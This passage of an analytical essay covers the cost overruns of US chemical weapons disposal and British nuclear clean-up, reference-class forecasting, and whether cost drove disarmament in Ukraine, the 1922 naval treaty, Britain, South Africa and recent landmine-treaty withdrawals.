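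In November 1985, before any treaty required it, Congress ordered the Pentagon to destroy the whole chemical weapons stockpile by September 1994. The United States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans the weapons, in 1993 and ratified it in 1997. The 1985 law originally provided for replacing the weapons rather than disarming. According to the notes to the United States Code's *Chemical and Biological Warfare Program* (1994), it required the Pentagon to destroy the old weapons "in conjunction with" buying binary ones, which keep two less dangerous chemicals apart until after firing. If the new weapons came late, the Pentagon could keep up to a tenth of the old ones for longer. Congress did not remove the link to binary weapons until 1992.

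GAO's *Chemical Munitions* (1985) gives the first estimate as about $1.7 billion to build and run a disposal plant at every storage site. Marshall and Handa put the initial estimate at $2.1 billion in 1986, and the Tribune gives $1.4 billion. The $1.7 billion figure has the best support, because GAO published it a week before the law passed and used it as the starting point in its later audits.

| Date | Estimated total cost | Expected finish |
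|---|---|---|
| 1985 | $1.7 billion | September 1994 |
| 1988 | $3.1 billion | April 1997 |
| April 1991 | $6.5 billion | July 1999 |
| July 1995 | $11.9 billion | April 2004 |
| April 1996 | $12.4 billion | December 2004 |
| September 2001 | $24 billion | after April 2007 |
| Outcome | $40–42 billion | July 2023 |

Auditors saw that the Army's cost estimates were too low but not by how much. GAO's *Chemical Weapons* (1991) found that the Army's reports to Congress lacked detailed analysis of costs and of what might change them. In January 1995, GAO's *Chemical Stockpile Disposal Program Review* (1995) found that the $11 billion estimate was understated by $113 million and likely to rise by as much as $348 million. Together, those corrections came to about 4% of the estimate, but the true cost exceeded it by nearly 300%.

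Workers in Kentucky destroyed the last rocket in the U.S. chemical weapons stockpile on 7 July 2023. The Tribune puts the total cost close to $42 billion. Axios' *U.S. destroys last of massive chemical weapons stockpile* cites an estimate of around $40 billion by John Isaacs of the Council for a Livable World, a disarmament group. When a reporter asked for the total at a Pentagon briefing that month, officials gave a figure only for the last tenth of the stockpile.

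On the higher figure, the programme cost about 25 times the first estimate of $1.7 billion, or roughly 2,400% more (2,400 times the estimate would be about $4 trillion). Some of the increase is inflation. American consumer prices rose about 2.8-fold between 1985 and 2023, so even if the Army had spent every dollar in 2023, the real cost would have been almost nine times the estimate. It spent much of the money earlier, when prices were lower, so the real multiple is higher, perhaps about twelve.

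### Why the cost grew

The Army made its first estimate before it had run a full-scale plant. The first such plant, on Johnston Atoll in the Pacific, began operating in June 1990. Testing took 31 months instead of 16, because a weapon exploded inside a furnace, a conveyor jammed and workers had trouble getting the agent out of the shells. The plant destroyed 17 rockets an hour in tests instead of the planned 24. In regular operation from January 1994 to May 1995, it averaged seven an hour.

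A job takes more than three times as long at seven an hour as at 24, and the Army has to pay the crew throughout. This mattered a lot because operations and maintenance, including salaries and utilities, took 52% of the money Congress provided up to 1996. By mid-1995 the Army had spent about $2 billion and destroyed 2% of the stockpile.

The job also grew. The 1985 law called for "maximum protection" of workers, the public and the environment, and it required the Army to dismantle each plant afterwards. The $1.7 billion estimate covered construction and operation, so it seems to have left out the cost of dismantling the plants, which Warren lists among the reasons for the later increases. In 1988 the Army began helping nearby communities to prepare for a leak, with sirens, protective clothing and evacuation plans. By 1995 it expected this programme to cost almost $975 million, more than half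 of the original $1.7 billion.

The Army could have saved money by building fewer plants, but the savings would have been small compared with the overrun. It considered sending the weapons to one or two central sites but decided in 1988 that moving them was too dangerous, and in 1994 Congress banned moving them between states. GAO calculated in 1997 that combining sites could save up to $2.6 billion in construction and operation, before paying for transport and emergency planning.

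Each state also had to approve its own plant. Kentucky and Indiana required the Army to show that burning chemical weapons would not harm health or the environment. The Centers for Disease Control said this would have taken a 30-year study. GAO's *Chemical Weapons* (2003) still listed permits, plant safety and public worries about emergency plans among the main causes of delay, along with budget shortfalls. It also criticised the Pentagon for frequent changes of leadership and the lack of an overall strategy. By then the cost estimate had risen from $15 billion in 1998 to $24 billion. The Los Angeles Times' *Disposal of Chemical Arms in U.S. Lags as Costs Mount* correctly described this as a 14-fold increase on the original estimate.

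### The dispute over incineration

The Army chose incineration to destroy its chemical weapons in 1981. The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, agreed in 1984 that it would cost less and leave less waste than neutralisation, which breaks down the agent with chemicals. Many people living nearby did not want the weapons burned. Craig Williams, a cabinetmaker and Vietnam veteran in Kentucky, began organising against the plan in 1984 after the Army could not tell residents what would come out of the chimney.

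Congress eventually halted plans for incinerators at Blue Grass in Kentucky and Pueblo in Colorado, which together held about a tenth of the stockpile, and told the Pentagon to find alternatives. Engineers had to design new plants for both sites. At Pueblo they broke down mustard agent with hot water and fed the product to bacteria. At Blue Grass they planned to treat the liquid left after neutralisation with very hot, high-pressure water, but decided the equipment was not safe enough. Trucks took the liquid to Texas instead, where a contractor burned it.

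Destroying the last tenth of the agent had cost a little over $13.5 billion by July 2023, according to the Department of Defense's *Senior Officials Host Media Roundtable on the Successful Destruction*. That is about $4.3 million per ton. If the whole programme cost $42 billion, the other sites averaged about $1 million per ton.

The difference is not a fair measure of what it cost to avoid incineration, because an incinerator in Kentucky would also have been expensive per ton. A plant has large fixed costs, and the Kentucky one had only 523 tons to destroy. The Department of Defense's *Selected Acquisition Report (SAR)* (2022) puts its full cost at $7.4 billion, or $14 million per ton, compared with $2.6 million per ton at Pueblo, which had five times as much agent. Opposition to incineration also can't explain most of the early growth in the estimate, though it had caused some of the delay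 by 1995. The estimate had already risen sevenfold by then, when the Army still intended to build incinerators at all nine sites.

Delay made the work harder. By 2022 workers at the Kentucky plant were finding corroded rockets and cracked explosive charges, and managers planned a separate process for those too risky to put through the main plant. Some old mustard agent had solidified, so workers couldn't drain it and had to destroy the shells with heat.

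Even the last cost estimates were unreliable. The 2022 report put the total for the two sites at $14.3 billion, including closure. Seven months later, officials had spent $13.5 billion and expected closure to cost another $2–3 billion. The United States had missed the treaty's original 2007 deadline and obtained extensions to September 2023 (Rozei, 2023, *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*). The Army kept the Kentucky site under its special rules for chemical agents until December 2025 (Wheaton, 2026, *Chemical stockpile destruction milestone leaves lasting legacy*).

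In 1997 the US Army estimated that finding and destroying the chemical weapons it had buried decades earlier would cost $14.5 billion and take until 2033, though it had only a vague idea of what was in the ground. The Chemical Weapons Convention exempts weapons buried before 1977 as long as they stay buried, so a government that digs up old shells takes on a cost it could otherwise avoid.

### Britain's nuclear clean-up bill

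Governments can also lose sight of a retirement cost because of how they report it. Britain's Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, a public body, cleans up the country's oldest nuclear sites, above all Sellafield in north-west England, and the work will last more than a century. Each year the authority's accounts give the present value of the cost of this work, using the formula from the beginning of this reference and discount rates that the Treasury sets for public accounts. Officials use a separate rate to evaluate new projects.

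| End of March | Future costs before discounting | Present value in the accounts | Long-term discount rate, after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | £117 billion | £161 billion | −0.8% |
| 2017 | £119 billion | £164 billion | −0.8% |
| 2018 | £121 billion | £234 billion | −1.6% |
| 2019 | £124 billion | £131 billion | about 0 |

The discount rates were negative because the government could borrow at less than expected inflation. A negative rate makes a distant cost count for more than the same cost today, so the present value can exceed the sum of the payments.

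Between 2017 and 2018, the estimated cost of the work rose by £2 billion, while its present value rose by £70 billion. The next year, the estimated cost rose by another £3 billion, but the present value fell by £103 billion. Changes in the discount rate caused almost all of the movement in present value in both years. The largest proportional increase came between March 2015 and March 2016, when the present value more than doubled from about £70 billion after the Treasury cut the long-term discount rate from 2.2% to −0.8%. That cut raised the present value of £1 billion due in 60 years from about £270 million to £1.6 billion.

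The total in the accounts has continued to swing, from about £237 billion in March 2022 to £124 billion a year later and £105 billion in March 2024. It fell mainly because interest rates had risen, not because the clean-up was getting much cheaper. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, reported in 2024 that Sellafield alone would cost £136 billion before discounting, nearly 19% more in real terms than the 2019 estimate.

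That increase is serious but much smaller than the changes caused by discounting. Ministers can best judge whether the work is under control from the undiscounted cost in constant prices. The present value is more useful for deciding whether to do a job now or later, if the discount rate is sensible. Both figures come too late to influence the decision to build Sellafield, whose early designers were in a hurry to make plutonium for bombs and gave little thought to dismantling the buildings.

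### Which projects overrun most

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish researcher who studies large projects, has collected cost records for more than 16,000 of them. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), written with the journalist Dan Gardner, he compares the projects' final costs, adjusted for inflation, with the estimates used to approve them.

| Type of project | Average overrun | Share at least 50% over |
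|---|---|---|
| Nuclear waste storage | 238% | 48% |
| Nuclear power | 120% | 55% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 75% | 37% |
| Defence | 53% | 21% |
| Oil and gas | 34% | 19% |
| Roads | 16% | 11% |
| Wind power | 13% | 7% |
| Solar power | 1% | 2% |

Flyvbjerg's explanation is that a solar farm consists of thousands of identical panels, so builders learn quickly and a mistake affects only a small part of the work. A nuclear waste store is usually a single large structure of a kind nobody involved has built before. He also thinks planners are often too optimistic, and that some deliberately underestimate costs to get a project approved.

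Average cost overruns are less reliable for rare projects than for common ones. Countries have built many thousands of roads but few nuclear waste stores, so one disastrous project can change the waste average considerably. The averages also depend on which estimate the final cost is compared with. Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui argued in 2018 that Flyvbjerg's earlier transport figures exaggerated overruns, partly because they included estimates made before engineers had settled the design.

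The size of the chemical weapons programme's overrun depends on the starting date. Measured from 1985, the overrun was at least 770% after inflation, much worse than the average for nuclear waste. Measured from 1995, when the Army had been running a plant for five years, the final cost was 3.5 times the estimate before adjusting for inflation and at least 1.8 times after, a large overrun but within the usual range for nuclear projects. Much of the original error therefore came from estimating the cost of a job that nobody had yet designed or tried at full scale.

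The Army's motives are harder to judge. Because Congress had linked destroying the old weapons to buying new binary ones, a low disposal estimate helped anyone who wanted the new weapons. But the Army's inexperience is enough to explain a large error, and the audits don't show that officials hid a higher figure.

### Correcting an estimate with past results

Flyvbjerg's remedy is reference-class forecasting, which corrects an estimate by the record of similar projects. It builds on work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who argued in 1979 that people plan badly because they concentrate on the details of their own case. The method has three steps:

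1. Choose a group of finished projects that resemble the new one.
2. Find out how far each of them exceeded its estimate.
3. Raise the new estimate by enough to cover the share of past overruns that the owner wants to be safe against.

In 2004 Flyvbjerg calculated how much Britain's transport department should add to cost estimates to correct for overruns. Half of the past rail projects had overrun by more than 40%, and a fifth by more than 57%. A planner with a £100 million estimate for a railway should therefore budget £140 million to have an even chance of staying within it, or £157 million for an 80% chance.

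Reference-class forecasts can still fall well short of the final cost. Planners of Edinburgh's tram line had an estimate of £320 million, including an allowance for risk. A reference-class forecast raised that to about £400 million for an 80% chance of staying within budget. The line eventually cost £776 million, even though the city had shortened it. One overrun doesn't refute a forecast that allowed a one-in-five chance of exceeding the budget, but it shows that an 80% figure gives little indication of how large an overrun could be.

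For hazardous technologies, the main difficulty is finding similar projects. An analyst in 1985 who had Flyvbjerg's figures might have treated chemical weapons disposal as a nuclear waste project, the worst category in the table. Adding that category's 238% overrun to the Army's $1.7 billion estimate would have given $5.7 billion, or about $16 billion in 2023 prices. This forecast would have been much better than the Army's but still less than half the actual cost.

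Past projects are also a poor guide to cost when society changes its standard for adequate disposal. By 1969 the Army had long experience disposing of chemical weapons, but it had done so by putting them in pits and sinking them aboard ships. Average costs from that work would have been precise but useless for predicting the cost under a stricter standard. An analyst could at least have estimated what disposal would cost if the public stopped tolerating dumping, and shown that figure next to the main estimate.

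The Army had some relevant experience by 1985. In the mid-1970s it had neutralised nearly 4,200 tons of nerve agent and found the process hard to repeat reliably, and it had been testing disposal equipment in Utah since 1979. A few difficult trials weren't enough to estimate a probability, but they were a good reason to give Congress a wide range instead of a single number.

### What better estimates would have changed

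Governments probably forecast the cost of retirement worst, at least for technologies that leave toxic or radioactive material behind. Retirement comes decades after the first decision, under rules that nobody has written yet, and the owner may never have done the work before. The cost of building new designs is probably the next hardest to forecast. Upkeep of an existing system should be the easiest because last year's bill is a good starting point, though old equipment can still produce surprises. Accidents are hard to rank because an estimate of a rare accident's cost can be badly wrong for decades before anyone finds out.

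Because of discounting, better forecasts of disposal costs would rarely change the decision to build. If the government in the worked example at the start had underestimated disposal costs tenfold, its estimate of the total present value would have been only about 14% too low at a 3% discount rate and 5% too low at 7%. A perfect forecast would matter more if the discount rate were close to zero or the law required the owner to set money aside from the beginning.

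The decision to destroy the chemical weapons was also hard to change. Congress responded to repeated increases in the cost estimate by extending the deadline three times between 1988 and 1992. In 1997, GAO found general agreement that the weapons had to be destroyed, but disagreement about how to do it. By then the rockets were becoming more dangerous in storage, and after 1997 keeping the weapons would also have broken a treaty. This fits the view that governments pay for what they consider necessary, although in this case the spending was on destroying weapons.

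An accurate figure might have mattered more in 1985, before the commitment. In 1984 the National Research Council had recommended that the Army destroy the M55 rockets, keep most of the other weapons in storage and study other methods. That plan would have looked much more attractive if the estimated bill had been $42 billion instead of $1.7 billion. It might have led to a cheaper programme, or it might have left the United States with a large chemical arsenal when the treaty talks ended. Underestimating disposal costs makes a weapon look cheaper both to build and to give up.

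## Whether cost decided when states gave up or limited weapons

Governments that give up a weapon often mention the money they will save. The savings are usually real, but they don't show that cost decided the matter. If cost was decisive, officials should have worked it out before they chose, and states that faced similar costs should have made similar choices. A state should also have kept to its choice when a neighbour became more dangerous, because a new threat doesn't make a weapon cheaper to keep.

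These signs can mislead, because a president can know the treasury is empty without a study, and officials sometimes write studies to justify decisions they have already made. Expecting a state to hold firm under threat is also a demanding standard, since a sensible government weighs cost against need and may change its mind when the need grows. Still, if a state reverses its choice when the threat changes but the costs have not, cost was probably not the main reason for the original choice.

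### Ukraine's inherited arsenal

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Ukraine was left with the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal. *Interpreting the Bomb* (Sinovets and Budjeryn, 2017) lists 176 long-range missiles with 1,240 warheads, 44 heavy bombers with more than 1,000 cruise missiles, and 2,883 tactical (shorter-range) weapons. The Soviet Union had already paid to build them, but Ukraine still had to consider the costs of upkeep, custody, replacement and disposal.

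In July 1990, before Ukraine was independent, its parliament declared that it intended to become a neutral state that would not receive, make or acquire nuclear weapons. The historian Mariana Budjeryn gave two reasons in an interview, *When Ukraine Traded Nuclear Weapons for Security Assurances* (Giacomo, 2022). The Chernobyl accident of 1986 had turned many Ukrainians against nuclear technology and against Moscow. The missile units in Ukraine also took their orders directly from Moscow, and the declaration's drafters thought Ukraine could not become independent without cutting that link.

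The cost of upkeep was not among the reasons. In December 1991 Ukraine agreed to remove the tactical nuclear weapons by July 1992 and all the others by the end of 1994. Again, it did so without any known study of what keeping them would cost.

The foreign ministry's cost papers date from February 1993, when parliament was deciding whether to ratify the disarmament treaties. In *Possible consequences of alternative approaches to implementation of Ukraine's nuclear policy*, the foreign minister, Anatoliy Zlenko (1993), compared becoming a nuclear state, giving up the missiles altogether, and keeping some of them without nuclear warheads. He warned that building up a nuclear industry could undermine economic reform. But only one of the eleven drawbacks he listed to becoming a nuclear state mentioned expense, that of making fuel for power stations if Russia stopped supplying it. The rest were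 mostly about sanctions, Russian hostility, accidents and the risk of a pre-emptive attack. Saving money was the last of the eight advantages he listed for full disarmament.

Parliament's leaders asked for more detail, and two weeks later Zlenko (1993) sent rough figures in *Additional Information on Possible Consequences of Alternative Approaches to Ukraine's Nuclear Policy*. The karbovanets was Ukraine's currency at the time.

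| Item | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Upkeep of the existing missile force for seven years | 5 billion karbovantsi |
| Destroying it, including housing and retraining for staff | 5.6 billion karbovantsi, or $2.2 billion at American prices |
| A store for weapons-grade material | $1 billion |
| Reprocessing material from old warheads | $400–500 million a year |
| American aid on offer | $175 million, with another $150 million under negotiation |

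Seven years of upkeep would have cost nearly as much as destroying the whole force, and Ukraine would still have had to destroy it afterwards. Dividing the yearly upkeep by the disposal cost, as in the worked example at the start, gives a break-even discount rate of about 13%. A government that could borrow at normal rates would have saved money by starting the destruction at once. Ukraine had hyperinflation and a collapsing economy, so it might reasonably have delayed the expense. In April 1992, nuclear experts told President Leonid Kravchuk that the country had neither the money nor the equipment to dismantle the missiles by 1994.

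American aid made it easier to start early, though it is hard to say how much of the cost it covered. The $175 million offered was 8% of the cost at American prices, but more than six times the cost at the average exchange rate for 1992, because the karbovanets bought so little abroad. The true share was presumably somewhere in between, since Ukraine could pay its own workers in karbovantsi but had to import some of the equipment. The offer also required Ukraine to destroy all the weapons, so keeping even a few would have meant losing the money.

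### Warheads that Ukraine could not replace

Russian institutes had designed the warheads in Ukraine and still serviced them. Horbulin, in *Nuclear Disarmament of Ukraine*, recalls that the warranties on some warheads began to expire in 1993 and that some were getting warmer. After a warranty expires, specialists must inspect the warhead and then either replace some of its electrical parts or remake its nuclear material. Ukraine had no factory for this work and nobody trained to do it. The foreign ministry expected the warheads' service life to end within five to ten years, which fits Horbulin's account if the oldest warranties expired first.

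Horbulin, then head of Ukraine's space agency, spent more than thirty hours persuading members of parliament to disarm. In one session, he writes, Leonid Kuchma offered to put a missile in a reluctant member's yard and leave it there without maintenance. Kravchuk had made a similar point in 1992, saying that Ukraine could become "a hostage of its own missiles". These leaders saw upkeep partly as a safety problem, because weapons they could not pay to maintain would stay where they were and become more dangerous.

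Ukraine could probably have overcome the technical problems with enough time and money. Sinovets and Budjeryn report that in mid-1993 its space agency thought it possible to build a uranium enrichment plant, a warhead factory and a new guidance system for one type of missile, at a cost of $3 billion. Outside experts estimated that Ukraine would need 6 to 18 months to take control of launches from Moscow. Pakistan and North Korea started with much less and still built bombs, despite poverty and sanctions. At her book launch, summarised in VCDNP's *Inheriting the Bomb* (2023), Budjeryn said that Ukraine had a real but risky option of keeping the weapons it inherited.

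It is less clear what Ukraine would have got for the $3 billion. The SS-24, the newer of its two missile types, could not hit anything closer than 2,700 kilometres away, which ruled out targets in European Russia. The older SS-19 could reach Moscow, but it used toxic fuel and was due to wear out in 1998. Few Ukrainian leaders saw the weapons as a deterrent. Sinovets and Budjeryn found only one prominent advocate of nuclear deterrence, a former missile commander, and he wanted to run the force jointly with Russia.

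### What Ukraine wanted in return

Ukraine's relations with Russia worsened early in 1992, when Russian politicians claimed Crimea and the Black Sea Fleet based there. In February President Kravchuk stopped sending tactical weapons to Russia, and in April Ukraine's parliament demanded security guarantees for the first time. Yet the transfers resumed later that month and finished before the July deadline.

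In November 1993 Ukraine's parliament agreed to give up only 36% of the missiles and 42% of the warheads, and made the rest depend on guarantees and compensation. Ukraine asked for more in return because Russia had become more threatening, but the government never withdrew its promise to disarm.

The United States and Russia both pressed Ukraine hard for full disarmament. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's nukeless fate* (2023) reports that in April 1993 Kravchuk complained to the Georgian leader Eduard Shevardnadze that the two countries had been "twisting my arms". Russia also supplied the fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations, which produced about 30% of Ukraine's energy.

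Ukraine, Russia and the United States reached a deal in January 1994. Steven Pifer, a former American negotiator, describes its terms in *The Disintegration of the USSR* (Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues, 2025). Ukraine would send the warheads to Russia and get back reactor fuel made from an equivalent amount of uranium. The United States would pay for destroying the missiles, silos and bombers. Ukraine would also receive security assurances, which Russia, Britain and the United States signed in Budapest that December. Ukraine's parliament dropped its conditions after the January deal, and the last strategic warheads had left Ukraine by June 1996.

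Ukraine didn't raise another objection once others offered to pay, so the cost of dismantling seems to have been a genuine obstacle rather than an excuse. But that doesn't mean the offers to pay were the reason Ukraine disarmed.

Budjeryn told Giacomo that Ukraine's main aims were political. It wanted to join the world on good terms and to deal with Russia as an equal. The compensation mattered partly because it recognised the weapons as Ukraine's property, or "our stuff to give up", in Budjeryn's words. The security assurances were weaker than Ukraine had wanted and mostly repeated promises that the three powers had already made elsewhere, so they are unlikely to have been decisive by themselves. The prospect of isolation probably mattered more, and Ukraine's poverty made it worse because the country needed Western credit and Russian fuel.

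Belarus and Kazakhstan also inherited Soviet weapons without the industry to replace them, and both gave them up. Belarus joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, in 1993, and Kazakhstan joined in February 1994, according to Russia in Global Affairs. This is consistent with cost having decided, but both countries were under the same American and Russian pressure as Ukraine. Ukraine felt the least secure of the three and bargained the hardest, a difference that relations with Russia explain better than cost does.

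Pifer thinks Ukraine might well have chosen differently if its leaders had seriously expected a Russian invasion. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, 49% of Ukrainians polled favoured becoming a nuclear state again, up from an earlier peak of 33% in 1994. Ukraine has not tried to do so, but by then it would have had to start almost from nothing, so we can infer little from this about its choice in the 1990s.

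### The naval treaty of 1922

Cost had a larger role in the Washington Naval Treaty. After the First World War the United States, Britain and Japan were all building or planning bigger battleships. An American programme from 1916 included sixteen battleships and battlecruisers (fast ships with battleship guns but thinner armour). Britain came out of the war deep in debt. Japan's navy alone took about a third of the government's budget in 1921.

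Complaints about the expense clearly came before the decision to limit navies. In the summer of 1921 the US Congress added a request for talks with Britain and Japan to the navy's funding bill. When the talks opened in November, Charles Evans Hughes, the US Secretary of State, proposed scrapping 66 ships that the three countries had built, started or planned. Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted a smaller fleet than the American one, partly because he thought Japan could not win a building race against such a rich country.

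The final treaty limited the battleship fleets of the United States, Britain and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3, with smaller shares for France and Italy, and stopped most new construction for ten years. The Americans gave up the battleship *Washington* when it was about three-quarters finished and later sank it as a target. They ignored the sunk cost and saved the money needed to finish and run the ship. Japan refused to scrap the *Mutsu*, which it had just completed, and in return the others kept or built a few extra ships.

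The treaty limited total tonnage only for battleships, battlecruisers and aircraft carriers. Battleships took years to build in a few large shipyards, so rivals could count them without inspections, and cancelling one saved a great deal of money. Cruisers were cheaper, and Britain wanted many of them to protect its trade routes. The treaty capped the size of cruisers but not their number, and navies soon began competing to build cruisers instead. France refused tight limits on submarines. Some of the savings on battleships went into other ships until a further treaty in 1930 limited the smaller ships of the three largest navies.

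Cost was not the only motive even in 1922. The German fleet was gone, the United States wanted to end Britain's alliance with Japan, and Japan got an American promise not to fortify most US islands in the western Pacific. In December 1934 Japan, by then under much stronger military influence, gave notice that it would leave the agreement. Battleships had not become any cheaper, yet Japan went on to build the *Yamato*, the largest ever. High costs led the three navies to accept limits while none of them expected war soon, but did not keep Japan in the agreement once its aims had changed.

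### Britain's chemical weapons and South Africa's bombs

In July 1956 a British cabinet committee decided to give up chemical weapons. Britain had been making small amounts of the nerve agent sarin at a pilot plant in Cornwall and planned a full-scale factory. It cancelled the factory, avoiding the cost of building it, and began getting rid of its old stocks. The government was short of money and was already paying for nuclear weapons, which ministers expected to do more to deter the Soviet Union.

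Disposal was no obstacle, because Britain was still dumping chemical weapons at sea. In 1955 and 1956 it sank three old ships carrying about 71,000 captured German nerve gas bombs. If ministers had faced a bill close to what the United States later paid to destroy chemical weapons safely, keeping the old stocks in storage might have seemed cheaper.

Other countries chose differently. The United States, which could afford much more, produced a new nerve agent in the 1960s. France was closer to Britain in wealth and was also developing nuclear weapons, but it continued testing chemical weapons in the Algerian desert into the 1970s. In 1963 British ministers became more worried about Soviet chemical weapons and approved a small stock for retaliation, but Britain never built it. Cost was clearly an important reason for Britain's decision in 1956, and it may have been the decisive one, but only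 because Britain had nuclear weapons and an American ally to fall back on.

The evidence that cost was decisive is much weaker for South Africa. The country had built six nuclear bombs when F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989. He ended the programme and had the bombs dismantled, and South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, two years before he told the public about the bombs. De Klerk later put the programme's cost at roughly 700–800 million rand over ten years, less than the country was spending on its armed forces every month or two by the end of the 1980s.

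The threat to South Africa had also fallen before de Klerk decided to dismantle its bombs. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, where South Africa had been fighting, and the Cold War was ending. De Klerk wanted to end his country's isolation, and some observers suspect he also did not want to leave bombs to a future black-led government. Dismantling was cheap because the bombs were few and simple and the government kept the uranium. The low cost made dismantling easier but gave him little reason to do it.

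### Landmines

Anti-personnel mines cost far more to clear than to buy. In the 1990s the United Nations estimated that a mine cost $3 to $30 and that removing one cost $300 to $1,000. Even if a mine isn't cleared for 30 years, a $300 clearance job has a present value of about $124 at a 3% discount rate and $39 at 7%, both more than the mine's purchase price.

Most of the expense is in searching ground that turns out to be safe. Mine-clearance groups cleared 163 square kilometres in 2025 and destroyed 115,000 anti-personnel mines, or about one mine for every 1,400 square metres, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026). Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Ukraine listed some 132,000 square kilometres as possibly contaminated. Clearing all of it at the 2025 worldwide pace would take about 800 years, though the actual task is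 much smaller because surveys usually find that most suspected land has no mines.

The Ottawa Convention of 1997 banned anti-personnel mines mainly because of their external cost, the harm they do to civilians. Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, and at least 84% of them were civilians. Since the ban, 94 countries have finished destroying their stocks, more than 55 million mines in all. The United States, Russia and China never joined the convention.

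Five European members have now left the Mine Ban Treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025). The withdrawals took effect six months later, the last on 20 February 2026, leaving 162 members. According to Abramson's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (2026), Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, but the other members replied that the treaty does not allow this.

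The governments leaving the landmine treaty all gave Russia as the reason. The defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states said in March 2025 that the military threat had grown significantly and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice" (Poland's Ministry of National Defence's *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian and Polish Ministers of Defence*). Lithuania's foreign minister called Putin's Russia the "greatest long-term existential threat to Europe" (The Brussels Times' *Estonia and Lithuania withdraw from landmine treaty*). Finland said it based its decision on "an assessment of Finland's defence needs" (Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs' *Finland's withdrawal from Ottawa Convention to take effect*). The Barents Observer reported that the Finnish military thought mines would slow an attacker, reduce Finnish casualties and be simple enough for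 conscripts to use.

In Finland, cost was an argument for mines. UNITED24 Media's *Finnish government moves to reinstate anti-personnel mines to boost defense capabilities* quotes a description of them as an "economically effective weapon", and a Finnish researcher told AFP that leaving the mine ban treaty was a "cost-effective solution". But Finland decided to leave before it had a firm price for new mines. The first should arrive in 2027, and an official said a more accurate cost estimate would come as planning advanced (Euromaidan Press' *Helsinki plans domestic landmine manufacturing*). The Finnish peace group SaferGlobe (2025) had warned that clearance is expensive and that a country outside the treaty would probably get less help with it.

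These countries would be laying mines on their own land, so they can't expect foreigners to pay for clearing them. If costs restrain owners who have to pay them, the five should have been more reluctant to leave. But Finland says it will not lay mines in peacetime. Mines kept in storage don't need clearing, and if Russia invades, the future cost of clearance will seem small compared with the benefit of slowing the attack. A government that thinks the mines will help prevent a war may even expect them to save money.

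When the five states decided to leave the treaty, the threat had changed but the cost of clearing a mine had not fallen, so cost can't have been what had kept them in it. Landmines only partly support the view that cheap weapons are hard to restrain, because they are very cheap and most of the world has still renounced them for more than 25 years.

### Rival explanations

In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald offers an explanation for restraint that doesn't depend on cost. She argues that since 1945 American leaders have increasingly come to see using nuclear weapons as morally unacceptable. Fear of retaliation can't fully explain why they didn't use them against countries that had none, such as North Vietnam. Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino question how strong the taboo is. In a survey published in 2017, they found that about 60% of Americans would approve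 of a nuclear strike on an Iranian city if it saved the lives of 20,000 American soldiers.

Tannenwald's argument is about using weapons, so it is less useful for explaining why a state would give them up. It fits landmines better than nuclear disarmament. The United States is outside the mine ban treaty, but from the 1990s, when it joined the campaign against the banned mines, to 2025, it is known to have used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002. But Abramson reports that its defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered a looser policy in December 2025. Stigma can restrain a government without costing anything, but it seems to weaken under the same threats that weaken other kinds of restraint.

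Etel Solingen's *Nuclear Logics* (2007) links states' decisions about nuclear weapons to how their leaders stay in power. Leaders who depend on trade and foreign investment tend to avoid nuclear weapons because sanctions would hurt their supporters. Leaders who rely on protected industries, the army or nationalism have less to lose from sanctions. The cost in this argument is lost trade, which a weapons budget would not include. This argument could explain why Pakistan and North Korea accepted burdens that Ukraine did not.

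Solingen's theory fits South Africa well, since de Klerk wanted his country back in the world economy. Ukraine fits less well, because Kravchuk was slow to reform the economy even while seeking Western credit. India is harder to explain, because it began opening its economy in 1991 but still tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Solingen claims only to describe a tendency, so a single exception doesn't refute the theory.

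Studies of famous weapons may also miss much of the restraint states have shown, because people forget technologies that were never built. Matthijs Maas collects examples in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), including a 10-gigaton nuclear bomb proposed by the physicist Edward Teller and a Soviet forerunner of the internet. Maas also notes that states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered. Expense and safety worries both helped to end work on nuclear-powered aircraft. Other projects ended because of treaties, public pressure or quarrels between officials.

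Maas warns that people looking back tend to assume an abandoned technology could never have worked. Cost can mislead in a similar way, because officials who lose interest in a project, or lose a fight over it, can say it was too expensive without embarrassing anyone. Maas's list can't show how common this is, because he gathered candidate cases without comparing them with the technologies that states did build. He also says the exact reasons are often hard to establish.

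### The cases compared

| Case | Burden on the owner | Threat | Outside help | Outcome | Role of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 1991–96 | Nothing to build at first, but difficult upkeep and expensive replacement | Worrying, though few expected invasion | American money and Russian reactor fuel | Gave up all nuclear weapons | Contributory |
| Large warships, 1922 | Very high building and running costs | Low after the war | None, but rivals cut together | Limits lasted until 1936 | Decisive at first |
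| Britain, 1956 | A new factory to pay for, with cheap dumping of old stocks | High | American alliance | Gave up chemical weapons | Contributory, possibly decisive |
| South Africa, 1989–91 | Low | Falling | Little money, but an end to isolation | Dismantled its bombs | Minor |
| Landmines, 2025–26 | Cheap to buy, expensive to clear | Rising sharply | Possible loss of clearance aid | Five states left the ban | At most an excuse for leaving |

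In the two cases where cost may have been decisive, governments had another way to protect themselves. The naval powers could count on their rivals to cut too, and Britain had nuclear weapons. Finland and the Baltic states had neither safeguard in 2025, since Russia had never joined the mine ban and none of the four had its own nuclear weapons. They had NATO's protection, but it evidently did not reassure them enough to do without mines.

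## Whether nuclear power was held back by its own costs or by its rules

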